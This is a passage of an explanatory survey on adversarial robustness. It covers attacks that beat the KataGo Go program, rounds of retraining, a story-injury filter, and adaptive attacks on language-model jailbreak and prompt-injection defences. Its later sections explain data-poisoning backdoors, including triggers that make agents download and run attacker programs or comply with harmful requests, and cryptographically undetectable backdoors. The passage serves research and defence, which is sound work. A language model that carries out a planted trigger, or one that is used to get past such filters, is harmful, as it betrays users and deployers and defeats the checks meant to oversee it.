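The games used Tromp-Taylor rules, which let a computer score a finished board. An empty area counts for a player only if all the stones around it are that player's. The attacker's corner met this condition, but KataGo's much larger area did not, because the attacker's stones were still in it.

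Without search, KataGo plays about as well as a top-100 European player, but it lost 1,047 of 1,048 games to the attacker. Training the attacker took about 20 days on one Nvidia V100 processor, 0.13% of the computation used to train KataGo. In a separate sample of 250 games, KataGo lost the 247 games in which it passed and won the other three. After KataGo placed its last stone, its value output always gave it more than a 99.5% chance of winning. On average, it predicted a win by about 134 points when it was one move away from losing by 86.

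To check that passing caused the losses, Wang and colleagues prevented KataGo from passing until it had no useful moves left. The same attacker then lost all 1,600 test games. The patch barely changed KataGo's strength in ordinary play, but it created a new weakness because passing is the only safe choice in some rare positions. Another attacker learned to set up such positions and beat the patched version, but it lost to the original.

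In the online discussion *adversarial policies beat professional level go ais*, Go players objected that these wins depended on a technicality. When people finish a game, they agree on which stones could not survive further play and remove them before scoring. By that convention, KataGo had won and was right to pass. One commenter praised the program for playing by the rules its users care about.

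One of Wang's co-authors replied that KataGo had trained under several sets of rules, always receiving the current set as an input, and that none of KataGo's rules of this type would have counted these games as wins for it. Its training rules do remove scattered enemy stones automatically, but only inside territory that would be safe even if its owner never moved again, and KataGo's territory in these games did not meet that condition. The optional settings that make KataGo pass more readily against people were also off. At least one critic checked the definitions and withdrew the objection.

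A stronger criticism from the same discussion is that hardly anyone uses KataGo without search, and a little search removes the problem because KataGo then examines what happens if both players pass. With KataGo searching only eight visits per move, the attacker won just 15% of games. An attacker that modelled KataGo's search exactly won 88% at eight visits but only 8% at 16. Without search, the unpatched network is fragile in general. A script that played random moves around the edge of the board won 45% of its games when KataGo played black. The early pass therefore exposed a real error in the network, but the error would not matter to most users.

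### Capturing a ring of stones

Wang and colleagues then repeated the attack on the patched KataGo, where passing early could no longer decide the game. This time they increased the victim's search during training as well, up to 131,072 visits per move. The new attacker won by capturing a large group of stones, which counts under any rules of Go, so the objection about scoring does not apply.

The attacker prepares the capture over many moves. It first places a small group of stones that appears doomed, and KataGo surrounds the group with a ring of its own stones. The attacker then slowly builds a wall around the ring. With enemy stones inside and outside, the ring gradually runs out of liberties, but KataGo doesn't try to save it until it is too late.

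In one game that the team's Go expert analysed, KataGo's estimated chance of winning passed 90% before move 10. The attacker began the inner group at move 20 and started to surround the ring at move 74. KataGo could have saved the ring until move 189 with simple moves that a person with a few months' experience might find, but after that the game was lost. In most of the attacker's wins, KataGo's estimate stayed above 99% for most of the game and then collapsed, often one move before the capture.

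The ring attacker used only 600 visits per move, whatever the victim used:

| KataGo version | KataGo's visits per move | Games the attacker won |
|---|---|---|
| Patched | No search | 1,048 of 1,048 (100%) |
| Patched | 4,096 | 1,007 of 1,052 (95.7%) |
| Original | 4,096 | 973 of 1,000 (97.3%) |
| Original | 1 million | 82% of 50 |
| Original | 10 million | 72% of 50 |

At 4,096 visits, KataGo is far stronger than the best human players. At ten million visits, each move takes more than an hour on a powerful home computer. The attacker's win rate at ten million visits comes from only 50 games and is compatible with a true rate of about 58% to 84%, but even at 58% the attacker would win more often than not.

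This attack took much more computation than the early-pass attack. It used about 2,223 processor-days, just under 14% of the computation used to train KataGo. Most of that went to the victim's searches during the practice games, and the attacker played fewer than 2% as many games as KataGo had. An earlier version, trained with 7.6% of KataGo's training computation, already won 94% of its games against the patched program at 4,096 visits.

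More search helped KataGo. For each of ten lost games, the team's expert identified the last position from which KataGo could still have won. KataGo chose a losing move in all ten positions with the 1,600 visits it had used in those games, but found a correct move in eight with 500,000 visits. However, those losses were to an attacker that had trained against at most 256 visits. In the fully trained attacker's wins against ten million visits, KataGo's decisive mistake came an average of 8.4 moves before the capture, compared with 6.4 in the earlier games, so KataGo had to search further ahead to detect the threat. In five positions taken from losses at one million visits, KataGo still chose a losing move with a billion visits.

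David Wu suggests that KataGo's network misjudges rings badly because it passes information about liberties from stone to stone and cannot detect when that information has come full circle. It would then count the same liberties repeatedly and rate the group as very safe. Wang and colleagues tested whether the ring shape itself was responsible by changing one or two stones to break a ring while leaving the best move and the fate of every group the same. Many versions of KataGo evaluated the two boards very differently, and a few of the network's internal signals changed sharply. This supports the idea that the closed loop causes the error, though it doesn't confirm that the error comes from repeated counting. Rings are also very uncommon in normal play, so self-play would have given the network few chances to learn about them.

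### Why it matters that amateurs beat the attackers

Beating KataGo does not prove that an attacker has found a specific weakness, because a better Go program would also beat it, and so might KataGo itself after more training. Wang and colleagues therefore looked for a failure of transitivity. Skill is transitive if, whenever A beats B and B beats C, A also beats C. Rock-paper-scissors is a familiar exception. If KataGo beats human professionals, an attacker that beats KataGo through general skill should beat professionals too, and certainly amateurs.

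Both attackers lost to Tony Wang, one of the researchers and a novice at Go. Wang beat the ring attacker by 36.5 and 65.5 points. FAR AI's *Human games* lists his two wins against the early-pass attacker, each by more than 250 points on a board with 361 points. The ring attacker also played over 2,300 games in a month on a public Go server, where it ranked at about the level of a novice.

In these games, the attackers' search still predicted KataGo's replies rather than a human's, which put them at a disadvantage. Wang and colleagues doubt that a better model of people would have helped much, because the attacks often failed even against other versions of KataGo. For example, as the early-pass attacker trained against the newest version, its win rate against an older, weaker version fell to about 22%, although a generally strong player would have found the older version easier to beat.

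In game theory, a player's exploitability is how much more the best possible opponent could gain against that player than against perfect play. Nobody can calculate it for Go, which has about 10¹⁷² possible positions. A trained attacker gives a lower bound, because the best possible opponent would do at least as well. Specialists in multi-agent systems already knew that simple self-play could leave a player exploitable, and one of them criticised the work by Wang and colleagues for rediscovering a textbook fact. But that fact does not establish how large the weakness will be in a given program. Most of the machine-learning experts Wang and colleagues consulted beforehand expected the attack to fail.

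Another team, led by Finbarr Timbers, used a similar method against a copy of DeepMind's AlphaZero. Their attacker won 90% of games when the victim played without search and 65% when it searched with 800 visits. Wang and colleagues estimate that victim's strength as somewhere between the level of the world's top 300 players and slightly better than any human. The weakness is therefore not limited to KataGo's training run, though both victims learned by much the same method.

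### Other programs and a human attacker

The ring attacker had trained only against KataGo, and its search continued to predict KataGo's moves even when it played other programs. Wang and colleagues ran it unchanged against two other Go programs at settings they judged superhuman. It won 8 of 132 games (6.1%) against Leela Zero and 5 of 142 (3.5%) against ELF OpenGo. Those rates are low, but even the best human players almost never beat these programs.

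A person who understood the idea did far better. Kellin Pelrine, a member of the team and a strong amateur, studied the attacker's games and then played without a computer's help. Pelrine won 14 of 15 games against a KataGo-based program that was then the strongest available on the same public server. In the remaining game Pelrine also captured the ring, but the program had enough points elsewhere to win. Pelrine also won after giving the program a nine-stone head start, which would make a human professional virtually certain to beat any opponent. Pelrine beat KataGo and Leela Zero at 100,000 visits per move, and won six of nine games against Leela Zero at 4,096.

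A person could adapt the plan to each opponent's replies, whereas the attacking program relied on predicting KataGo's. Other players have since used the same plan against KataGo, Leela Zero, ELF OpenGo, FineArt and Sai. Finding the weakness took a million training games and unlimited queries to a copy of KataGo, but using it required only an understanding of the idea, even against programs the attacker had never been able to examine. KataGo's developer responded by adding ring positions to its training, but *Can Go AIs be adversarially robust?* (2024) reports that newly trained attackers could still beat later versions by capturing rings.

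## Why retraining on known failures leaves others

Adding ring positions to KataGo's training was the start of adversarial training, which in full is a loop:

1. Search for inputs on which the current system fails.
2. Add those inputs to the training data, with the right answers.
3. Train until the system handles them.
4. Search again, this time against the retrained system.

A developer who stops after step 3 knows only that the system handles the old failures. Write s(a, θ) for how often attack a succeeds against a system with weights θ. Let a₀ be the attack that prompted the retraining and θ₁ the weights afterwards. Two different numbers then describe the result:

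success of the fixed attack = s(a₀, θ₁)

success of an adaptive attack = max s(a, θ₁), over every attack a that the attacker can afford to find

The second number can never be smaller than the first, because an adaptive attacker can reuse a₀. As with exploitability in Go, researchers can find only lower bounds for the second number, so testing can show that a defence is weak but not that it is strong. Researchers working on image classifiers have repeated this cycle of defence and attack for years. *Position* (2025) recounts that adversarial training stopped attacks that took a single gradient step, attackers switched to many small steps, and researchers proposed a new defence, which later attacks also broke.

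The cycle of attack and retraining seems like it might end in Go, because the programs play far better than people, an attacker can make only legal moves, and strong play does not in principle conflict with safe play. The ring attack is also a clear first attack to defend against, since a person who understands it can teach a novice to stop it.

### Adding ring positions to KataGo's training

Tom Tseng and colleagues tested three defences in *Can Go AIs be adversarially robust?*, starting with the one KataGo already had. From December 2022, 0.08% of KataGo's self-play games began from handwritten positions based on the ring attack. The share grew to a few tenths of a percent as online players found other kinds of ring. After this training, KataGo never lost to the original attacker.

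Tseng and colleagues then resumed training the original attacker, this time against the retrained KataGo. The attacker's win rate rose from 0% to 92% with only a slight change of strategy. Its extra training took about 1,450 processor-days, 8% of the roughly 18,400 used for the defence. This comparison makes the attack look slightly more efficient than it was, because the defence's total covers all of KataGo's training since December 2022, and only a small part of that was spent on ring positions.

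Retraining KataGo on one ring attacker's games largely protected it from that attacker, but not from another one trained against the newer network. The first attacker, a retuned one, won 65% of its games against KataGo's December 2023 network at 4,096 visits per move. In February 2024 the developer added positions from that attacker's games to the training data, and by May its win rate against the newest network had dropped to 3%. Tseng and colleagues trained an older ring attacker against the May network for 293 processor-days. Using a larger, oblong ring, it won 75% of games at 4,096 visits and 56% at 65,536. It was still improving when they stopped.

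The December 2023 network also had a weakness that involved no rings. To encourage variety, the researchers started another attacker from an early stage of the original one, before it had learned to build rings. This attacker learned to set up positions in which KataGo gives away two stones, expecting to capture one in return. Most rules of Go forbid a move that recreates an earlier position of the whole board, and here that rule blocks the recapture, so a doomed group of the attacker's stones survives. With about 6% as much training as the network it attacked, the "gift" attacker won 91% of games at 512 visits, a setting at which KataGo is well above human level.

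David Wu, KataGo's developer, found that the network's raw outputs in these positions did not change when he switched to a different version of the repetition rule, although the network receives the rule as an input. The same shape comes up in ordinary games, where it is usually harmless, so the network may have learned that it is always harmless. The mistake is only two or three moves deep, and extra search often corrects it. After Wu added gift positions to the training data, the gift attacker lost all 200 test games against the May network.

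### Nine rounds of attack and defence

For the second defence, Tseng and colleagues repeated the cycle of attack and retraining nine times, starting from the 2022 version of KataGo. In each round, the victim played 82% of its training games against itself and 18% against a frozen copy of the latest attacker. The attacker then trained against the updated victim. The self-play games were meant to preserve the victim's general skill, and they mostly did, though the 2022 version beat the final victim in 66% of games when both used 4,096 visits.

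Every victim quickly learned to win more than 95% of its games, at 256 visits, against the attacker it was training on, and kept beating the attackers from earlier rounds. Learning to resist these known attacks took 282 processor-days over all nine rounds, while training the nine attackers took 5,114, about 18 times as much.

No victim had trained against the ninth attacker, which won 59% of games against the final victim at 4,096 visits and 42% at 65,536. Its total training was 26% of the victim's. The researchers also trained a fresh attacker against the final victim alone, again starting from the stage before attackers learned ring attacks. It learned a ring attack on its own and won 81% of games at 512 visits, using less than 5% of the victim's computation, but it won only 4% at 4,096 visits. A second fresh attacker had similar results, winning 91% at 512 visits and 5% at 4,096.

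The ninth attacker used 26% of the compute that went into training its victim. An attacker can always win half its games by training its own copy of the victim from scratch, so winning half never requires more than 100%. The ninth attacker needed much less than that, but still a lot, because the victim's total includes all the compute KataGo had used to learn Go in the first place. Someone with a home computer could not repeat the attack from scratch, but might not need to after watching the games, because a human expert reproduced several of the new attacks by hand.

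### Changing the network

KataGo's network was convolutional, so each layer combined information from neighbouring points of the board. This fits Wu's suggestion that the network evaluates groups by passing information about liberties from stone to stone, and that this process goes wrong on rings. In a transformer, the design behind most language models, any part of the board can influence any other within a single layer. If the convolutional design caused the weakness, a transformer might not have it.

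Tseng and colleagues trained a transformer by self-play until it was about as strong as a top professional, and it won two of three games against professionals. The original ring attacker had never played against the transformer but still won 2.5% of games at 512 visits, when a player of its general skill should win none. After another 409 processor-days of training, compared with 563 for the transformer, the attacker won 78% of games at 65,536 visits, a level at which the researchers estimate that the transformer was superhuman. The weakness appeared early in the transformer's training and showed no sign of shrinking as the transformer grew stronger.

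The transformer had only 16 layers, and a deeper one might do better. But the researchers doubt that a few more layers would help, since this one misjudged a ring even on an 11-by-11 board, where there is little distance to cover.

### How much protection remained

| Victim | Attacker | Victim's visits per move | Attacker's wins |
|---|---|---|---|
| KataGo, 2022, no defence | Original ring attacker | 4,096 | 97% |
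| KataGo, December 2023 | Retuned ring attacker | 4,096 | 65% |
| KataGo, December 2023 | Retuned ring attacker | 65,536 | 27% |
| KataGo, May 2024 | Retuned ring attacker | 4,096 | 75% |
| KataGo, May 2024 | Retuned ring attacker | 65,536 | 56% |
| After nine rounds | Ninth attacker | 4,096 | 59% |
| After nine rounds | Ninth attacker | 65,536 | 42% |
| After nine rounds | Fresh attacker | 512 | 81% |
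| After nine rounds | Fresh attacker | 4,096 | 4% |
| Transformer | Retuned ring attacker | 65,536 | 78% |

The first two defences helped somewhat. The undefended KataGo lost 72% of its games even at ten million visits, whereas the retrained versions lost far fewer with a small fraction of that search. Attackers also needed more compute to win. But the 4% is weak evidence of safety at high search, because training an attacker against a victim that searches deeply takes a lot of compute, so the researchers had trained these attackers against no more than 512 visits. Attackers can also improve suddenly. The original ring attacker improved little for several hundred processor-days before its performance jumped.

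Tseng and colleagues propose a stricter standard called human robustness. A system fails it if, at any moment, an ordinarily skilled person could take over and reliably get a much better result. None of the defended programs passed. An amateur can beat the ring attack almost every time by capturing the small group inside the ring before the ring runs out of liberties.

The researchers blame weak generalisation. From round to round, the attackers varied the size of the inner group, its position and the stones around it. A person who can stop one version can stop nearly all of them, but the network's defence carried over only partly from one version to the next. Wu adds that every kind of fight in Go, including ring fights, has an enormous number of variations, but self-play explores only the ordinary kinds well. An attacker has no reason to look further once it finds a version that works,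 so each round of the loop exposes one or two versions and leaves the rest.

KataGo may still misjudge a ring it has trained on when the capture is many moves away. Wu, writing as lightvector in *Kellin Pelrine Beats AI*, said that an early retrained network had improved mostly on positions a few moves from the final capture. He expected an attacker to get around this by making the loss inevitable much earlier, until further training extended the improvement to earlier positions.

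The number of retraining rounds needed depends on how well each fix generalises. Suppose, for illustration, that there are 1,000 versions of the ring attack and each round finds one. If learning to stop that version also stops nine others, retraining takes 100 rounds, but if it stops 499 others, two rounds are enough. In the nine real rounds, the attack took about 570 processor-days per round, so 100 rounds would take 57,000, more than twice what KataGo's entire training had used by 2022. Tseng and colleagues therefore want ways to find attacks with less computation. They also suggest training against a varied population of opponents, because the convolutional design was not the cause, which leaves self-play as the most likely one.

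### KataGo since 2024

KataGo has become stronger, but it isn't clear that it has become safer. According to KataGo's public training site, volunteers have contributed more than 95 million training games, and in April 2026 the project began using a much larger network for self-play. It has since released transformer networks. These give noticeably stronger analysis at about the same speed, according to *transformers are here better analysis for everyone*, a post by the commercial Go service AI Sensei. The earlier transformer's losses are a reason not to assume that the new design has fixed the ring problem.

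No published study appears to have trained new attackers against the networks of 2025 or 2026. Go Magic's *David Wu on Building KataGo, the Limits of Go AI*, an undated interview, lists circular groups among the things that Go programs still find hard. Ke Jie, who has won eight world titles, said on a livestream in August 2026 that people can now beat the best programs by playing moves that look idiotic, even after giving the programs a nine-stone head start (凤凰网, *围棋八冠王柯洁分享必赢AI方式*, 2026). His remarks match what the earlier experiments found, but he was describing other people's discovery rather than reporting a test. Shin Jin-seo's two wins against KataGo that July are not evidence about circular groups. The Korea Times reported that Shin played calmly for territory in the deciding game.

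### A filter for injuries in stories

A Go program can learn from an objective score, but in 2022 Daniel Ziegler's team at Redwood Research, an AI safety nonprofit, tried adversarial training on a task where only people could judge what counted as a failure. A language model read three sentences of a story and proposed a fourth. A second model, the filter, estimated the risk that the proposed sentence described someone getting hurt, and blocked it if the estimate was above a threshold.

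The team set the threshold so strictly that the filter blocked more than half of all proposals. This barely reduced quality, since raters preferred the unfiltered sentences only about 51% of the time. On ordinary stories, about 2.5% of the original continuations described an injury, and the strict threshold cut the estimated rate to 0.003% without any adversarial training.

Contractors then hunted for sentences that described an injury and still got past the filter. Some of them used a tool that helped them rewrite a passage piece by piece. The team trained the filter on several thousand of these failures and sent the contractors back to attack the new version:

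| | Before adversarial training | After |
|---|---|---|
| Injuries that pass the filter on ordinary stories | 0.003% | 0.002% |
| Time to find a failure, with the tool | 13 minutes | 26 minutes |
| Time to find a failure, without the tool | 20 minutes | 44 minutes |

The first row has wide error margins and may show no real change. In the other two rows, which measure adaptive attacks, the filter became about twice as hard to beat. A contractor with the tool would still find about 18 failures in an eight-hour day. The filter did much better against old attacks. Later versions stopped most of the failures people had found in earlier versions, while earlier versions missed most of those found later. The same thing happened over the nine rounds of Go.

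Redwood's team first presented the project as a success, then added a note saying that the tone had been too positive for "somewhat weak results". In a direct comparison, the tool made contractors about twice as fast at finding failures. An especially generous comparison had made it look a thousand times better because the baseline was reading random stories, and people without the tool do not search at random. Finding a failure by random reading would have taken about 30,000 labelled examples and $10,000, whereas a contractor with the tool could find one for about $8.

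The team also no longer fully stood by some of its more theoretical claims. One was that training a program to attack the filter would be pointless, because two models built from the same base should have learned roughly the same things, so the filter would recognise whatever the attacker could produce. The Go results are evidence against this as a general rule, since the ring attacker learned to exploit positions that KataGo's much larger network misjudged.

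The filter's small size and limited training data may partly explain the project's modest result. The model had 304 million parameters and only about 4,900 tool-assisted examples from which to learn the many ways someone can get hurt in a story. A larger model should learn more from each example, but this experiment can't show whether it would learn enough to make finding a failure take weeks instead of minutes.

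### Adaptive tests of language-model defences

Developers of chatbots and agents face the same problem with inputs that get round a model's restrictions and with indirect prompt injection. In *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025), Nasr, Carlini and colleagues retested 12 published defences with adaptive attacks, which succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of them. The original papers had reported attack success rates near zero for most of the defences.

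Training against an attacker that keeps learning helps. *Safety Alignment of LMs via Non-cooperative Games* (2025) trained an attacking model and a defending model against each other. Three established attack methods succeeded 45–62% of the time against the original model and 7–25% of the time against the trained one. These methods adjust their prompts to the model's replies, but nobody had redesigned them to beat this defence, so a determined attacker might do better.

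The result of an adaptive test also depends on how long the attacker can keep trying. *Benchmarking Web Agent Defenses Against Adaptive Visual Prompt Injection* (2026) gives its attacker up to ten rounds of queries against each defended agent, but a defence that survives ten rounds may not survive a thousand. *AutoDojo* (2026), which rewords prompt injections until they get past the defence in place, argues more broadly against detectors, because after a developer retrains one on the reworded attacks, the attacker can always run the same search again. The strongest defences in its tests restricted where an agent could get the inputs for its tool calls, rather than trying to recognise malicious text. Even an injection that fooled the model then had less power to direct the agent.

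### Attacking the model from inside

The methods described so far all require someone to find an input that fails, but some failures may be triggered only by inputs that nobody can construct. Redwood's team gave a deliberately contrived example of a model that misbehaves only after it sees a valid record of Bitcoin transactions long enough to show that the year is 2030. Producing a valid record that long would take more computation than any tester has. But the model may have an internal pattern of activity that represents "it is 2030", and a tester who can alter the model's activity could switch that pattern on directly.

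Latent adversarial training uses this idea. It alters the model's activations, the numbers that pass from one layer to the next, instead of the input. Split the network into its early layers f and its later layers g, so that an input x produces the output g(f(x)). Ordinary adversarial training adds a small change δ to the input, which makes the output g(f(x + δ)). Latent adversarial training adds δ after the early layers instead:

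minimise over θ: sum over examples of max over δ of L(g(f(x) + δ), y)

The loss L, the right answer y and the limit on the size of δ work as in ordinary adversarial training. The latent version can reach internal states that no search of inputs would find. It can also reach states that no input could produce, and training on those is wasted. Casper, Schulze and colleagues (2024), in *Defending Against Unforeseen Failure Modes with Latent Adversarial Training*, reduced this waste by keeping each altered activation within the range seen on ordinary examples. They use the internal attacks to prepare the model for attacks from outside it that the developer has not thought of, and do not expect real attackers to reach inside the model.

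Latent adversarial training worked best on images. Casper and colleagues trained an ImageNet classifier with this method and with ordinary adversarial training, then attacked it in 18 ways that neither method had used. The latent method improved the best available trade-offs between accuracy on ordinary images and accuracy under attack by 68% more than ordinary adversarial training did. Ordinary adversarial training often left the classifier more vulnerable to the new attacks than no adversarial training, so training against one kind of attack can weaken a model against another.

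The latent method had almost no advantage on text. Casper and colleagues trained a classifier on Redwood's injury data and tested it on failures that Redwood's contractors had written. The latent method improved results only 1.1% more than the ordinary method, which here altered the numerical codes for words. The contractors had written those failures to beat other classifiers, so the test used fixed attacks. The researchers also tried several layers and kept the one that performed best, which would be harder for a developer facing unknown attacks.

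They also tested whether either method could remove a planted trigger when the defender didn't know what it was. Both sometimes helped, but in some settings a language model responded to its planted trigger more readily after either kind of training.

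## Failures planted through training data

An attacker who can add to a model's training data can create a failure input instead of searching for one. The attacker writes examples in which a chosen pattern, the trigger, comes just before a chosen misbehaviour. Training adjusts the weights to predict these examples along with all the others, so the model learns the pairing. Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) describes the result as a learned conditional instruction to carry out the attacker's chosen activity whenever the trigger phrase appears. Researchers call this hidden behaviour a "backdoor" and the tampering "data poisoning".

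If the trigger appears only in the poisoned examples, learning to associate it with the planted failure lowers the loss on those examples and need not raise it on any others. The model therefore behaves normally on ordinary tests, which do not contain the trigger. A natural rare failure might turn up once in a few million conversations, but a trigger of ten random letters has about 141 trillion possible values, and users have no reason to type the right one.

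*Lethe* (2025) also describes backdoors that respond to a topic, a writing style or a sentence structure rather than a fixed string, and others that need several triggers at once.

### The 250-document experiment

Earlier experiments assumed that the attacker controls a fixed share of the training data, such as 0.1%. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (October 2025), Souly, Rando and colleagues from Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute tested whether an attack's success depends on that share. They trained language models with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion parameters from scratch. They normally trained each model on about 20 tokens per parameter, a common rule for using computing power efficiently, so the largest model received more than 20 times as much text as the smallest.

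The researchers scattered 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents through the training data. Each document began with up to 1,000 characters of genuine text, followed by a short trigger phrase and 400 to 900 random tokens. They wanted each model to write gibberish after the trigger and normal text otherwise. They also trained versions of the two smaller models on half or twice the usual amount of text. They ran every combination three times, for a total of 72 models.

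The researchers had each model continue 300 passages with and without the trigger, then compared the perplexity of the continuations, a measure of how unpredictable text is. A perplexity of 50 corresponds to choosing each token from 50 equally likely ones. They counted an attack as successful if the trigger raised perplexity by more than 50. With 250 or 500 poisoned documents, the increase exceeded 200 at every model size by the end of training, but with 100 documents the attack failed at every size.

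The models differed more in how strongly the attack affected them than in whether it worked. In Anthropic's charts, 250 documents raised the perplexity of the 600-million-parameter model by about 240, and that of the two largest models by 400 to 500. With 500 documents, the increases were much closer across the four model sizes. The 7- and 13-billion-parameter models began producing gibberish after about 100 to 125 poisoned documents, so the failed runs with 100 may have used slightly too few.

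The amount of clean text also made little difference when the model size stayed the same. Souly and colleagues resumed training Pythia, an open model with 6.9 billion parameters, and taught it to switch from English to German after a trigger. They varied the poisoned share from 0.1% to 5%, and the attack's success still depended mainly on how many poisoned examples the model had seen. Larger models may learn more from each example, which would offset the extra clean text, but that would not explain this result, because the model size was fixed.

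The same pattern appeared in fine-tuning, the further training of a finished model on a smaller dataset. The trigger made Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct comply with harmful requests it otherwise refused. According to a formula Souly and colleagues fitted to the results, 80% success requires about 30 poisoned examples in a dataset of 1,000 and only about 34 in a dataset of 100,000.

### Why a constant count matters

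The poisoned documents averaged 1,680 tokens each. An attacker who needed 0.1% of the training data would have to write far more of them for a larger model:

| Model size (parameters) | Training tokens | Documents needed for a 0.1% share | Share taken up by 250 documents |
|---|---|---|---|
| 600 million | 12 billion | 7,100 | 0.0035% |
| 2 billion | 40 billion | 24,000 | 0.001% |
| 7 billion | 140 billion | 83,000 | 0.0003% |
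| 13 billion | 260 billion | 155,000 | 0.00016% |

Because the attack needs a constant number of poisoned documents, a larger training set doesn't add to the attacker's work, but it gives the developer more text to check, from more sources. If the attack needed a constant share of the data, larger training sets would protect models because the attacker would have to plant more documents. A filter that catches 99% of poisoned documents would force the attacker to plant 25,000 to get 250 through, but that number is also the same for every size of training set.

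Anthropic points out that getting text into a training set at all has always been harder for attackers than producing enough documents. An attacker who could guarantee the inclusion of one web page could make that page longer. Developers also have the advantage of inspecting the data and the model after the attacker has acted.

The study did not test models above 13 billion parameters, or whether complex behaviours such as writing insecure code can be planted during pretraining, the first and largest stage of training. It also did not establish whether backdoors survive realistic post-training, the later stages that turn a text predictor into an assistant. In small tests, further training on clean text slowly weakened the German backdoor, and training on German questions with English answers almost removed it from Pythia. But those examples contradicted the planted behaviour, and a developer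 who doesn't know what an attacker planted can't target it so precisely.

### Backdoors that survive later training

Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, tested a fuller training process and a more dangerous planted behaviour, which was to download and run a program chosen by the attacker. They trained models with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens, 0.1% of them poisoned, then used clean data to turn the models into agents that operate a computer through typed commands.

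The trigger was a file path containing a particular company's name. In the finished agents, it produced the malicious command on 92.7% of test requests for the largest model, 51.9% for the middle one and 13.1% for the smallest. These figures count a request as a success if any of 32 tries produced the command, so an 8% chance per try on every request would be enough to give the largest model's result. A rare string planted in the material the agent read worked on 10.5% of requests, even with the largest model.

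The poisoning did not show up in general benchmark scores. After pretraining, the largest poisoned models averaged 58.5%, against 58.3% for a clean model. Attack success was also low at that stage and rose only when clean post-training taught the models to respond to requests. A developer who tested for the backdoor before post-training could therefore have missed it. Yet people at the targeted company would trigger it in their normal work, because their file paths contain the company's name.

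These experiments used far more poison than the 250-document study, about 100 million tokens compared with 420,000. The attack still sometimes worked on the largest model when poison made up 0.0005% of the training data, or about 500,000 tokens. Every model was trained on the same amount of text, so the results show an effect of model size but not whether the required number of poisoned documents stays constant as the training data grows.

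Larger models retain some kinds of poisoning less well than smaller ones. *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* (2026) used comments on public discussion pages to make models favour one named entity over another. Clean instruction training left about 40% of the effect in a model with 65 million parameters, but less than 15% in models with 709 million and 1.3 billion. This poisoning changed a general preference, which clean examples can correct directly. They cannot contradict a response to a trigger that they never contain, so the absence of a trigger here may explain why the larger models did not retain the poisoning better.

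### Planting a cost

An attacker can also plant behaviour that wastes resources. In *Denial-of-Service Poisoning Attacks on Large Language Models*, Gao, Pang and colleagues (2024) first asked seven models for extremely long outputs, such as a word repeated thousands of times. The replies averaged less than 2,000 tokens. Gao and colleagues traced this limit to the length of the replies in the models' fine-tuning data, which suggested that adding a single much longer example might remove it.

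Researchers fine-tuned GPT-4o on nine clean examples and one poisoned example, which paired a request to repeat something with a reply of the maximum length. This cost less than a dollar. On 100 new requests for repetition, the poisoned model ignored the number of repetitions requested and its replies averaged 16,384 tokens, the most it could produce. That is about 34 times the 489-token average of a version fine-tuned on ten clean examples. On ordinary questions, the poisoned model's replies were about as long as before, and their average quality score was still 9.4 out of 10.

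This attack has no hidden trigger, since anyone who asks for repetition can set it off. For a hidden trigger, Gao and colleagues assumed that the attacker controls the whole fine-tuning process and publishes the resulting model. A language model normally ends a reply by producing a special stop token. The attacker adds a penalty to the training loss that lowers the probability of this token at every position in the poisoned examples. Four open models then averaged between 13,658 and 16,384 tokens when the trigger was present, and between 80 and 164 when it was absent. (Sponge poisoning, by contrast, makes a model use more energy on ordinary inputs.)

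Gao and colleagues also planted wasteful behavior in agents. After the trigger, coding agents wrote programs that never finished, and shopping agents kept trying to buy a product whose purchase button did not work. Agents operating a computer issued a command to wait for almost 28 hours, which uses very few tokens but a lot of time. The agents behaved this way in 90% to 100% of tests with the trigger and in none without it.

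### What "undetectable" means

*Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) proves that even a thorough inspection can miss some backdoors. In its example, a bank hires an outside company to train a classifier for loan applications. The company delivers an accurate classifier but keeps a secret key that lets it slightly alter any application so that the classifier approves it.

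A backdoor is undetectable in their sense if no efficient algorithm can tell the attacker's classifier from an honestly trained one noticeably better than guessing. An algorithm is efficient if its running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the problem's size. The proofs cover black-box and white-box undetectability, where these terms describe the inspector's access to the model rather than the attacker's.

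The black-box construction works on any classifier and uses digital signatures. The holder of a secret key can sign a message, and anyone with the matching public key can check the signature but not forge one. The attacker treats part of each input as a message and another part, such as the last digits of the loan amount, as a possible signature. The attacker then adds a component that checks the signature and, if the signature is valid, changes the classifier's output. The proof assumes only the existence of one-way functions, which are easy to compute but infeasible to reverse. Someone who reads the model's code may notice the signature check but cannot find an input that sets it off.

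The white-box construction hides the backdoor from that reader too, but it covers only certain simple networks. One of them computes

output = sign of the sum of wᵢ cos(2π(gᵢ · x + bᵢ))

Training chooses the weights wᵢ but leaves the random lists of numbers gᵢ fixed. The attacker draws these lists from a slightly different distribution, so that for a secret key k, each product gᵢ · k is close to a whole number plus one half. Adding k to the input x then shifts every cosine by about half a turn. Since cos(θ + π) = −cos θ, this changes the sign of every term and therefore of the output.

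An inspector would have to solve a problem called Continuous Learning With Errors to distinguish the attacker's numbers from numbers chosen honestly. This problem is at least as hard as certain problems about lattices, which are regular grids of points in many dimensions. The same lattice problems underlie encryption designed to resist quantum computers. A similar construction for another type of network with one hidden layer relies on the difficulty of a different problem, sparse principal component analysis.

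Some planted triggers may still be detectable. These proofs assume an attacker who runs the training and can tamper with the model or its random numbers, whereas someone who posts poisoned documents online can do neither. The white-box proof also does not cover language models, whose training adjusts all the layers. Goldwasser and colleagues write that data-poisoning strategies "likely fail to be undetectable", because statistical methods can find the traces they leave.

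Kaneko (2026), in *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic*, proved a related limit on poisoning. If an attacker plants a rule for recognising triggers by training a model on 1,000 examples, each labelled as containing a trigger or not, a defender with 1,000 similar labelled examples can run the same training and get a model that recognises triggers about as well. An attacker therefore cannot use examples to plant a rule that no efficient algorithm can learn from examples.

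The proof assumes that the defender has labelled examples of the trigger and that the attacker's rule influenced training only through the labels. An auditor who suspects a model but has no such examples must first find some. Kaneko's result therefore limits how well an attacker can protect a trigger rule after defenders have seen it in use, but it does not guarantee that they will notice the backdoor.

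### Detecting planted triggers

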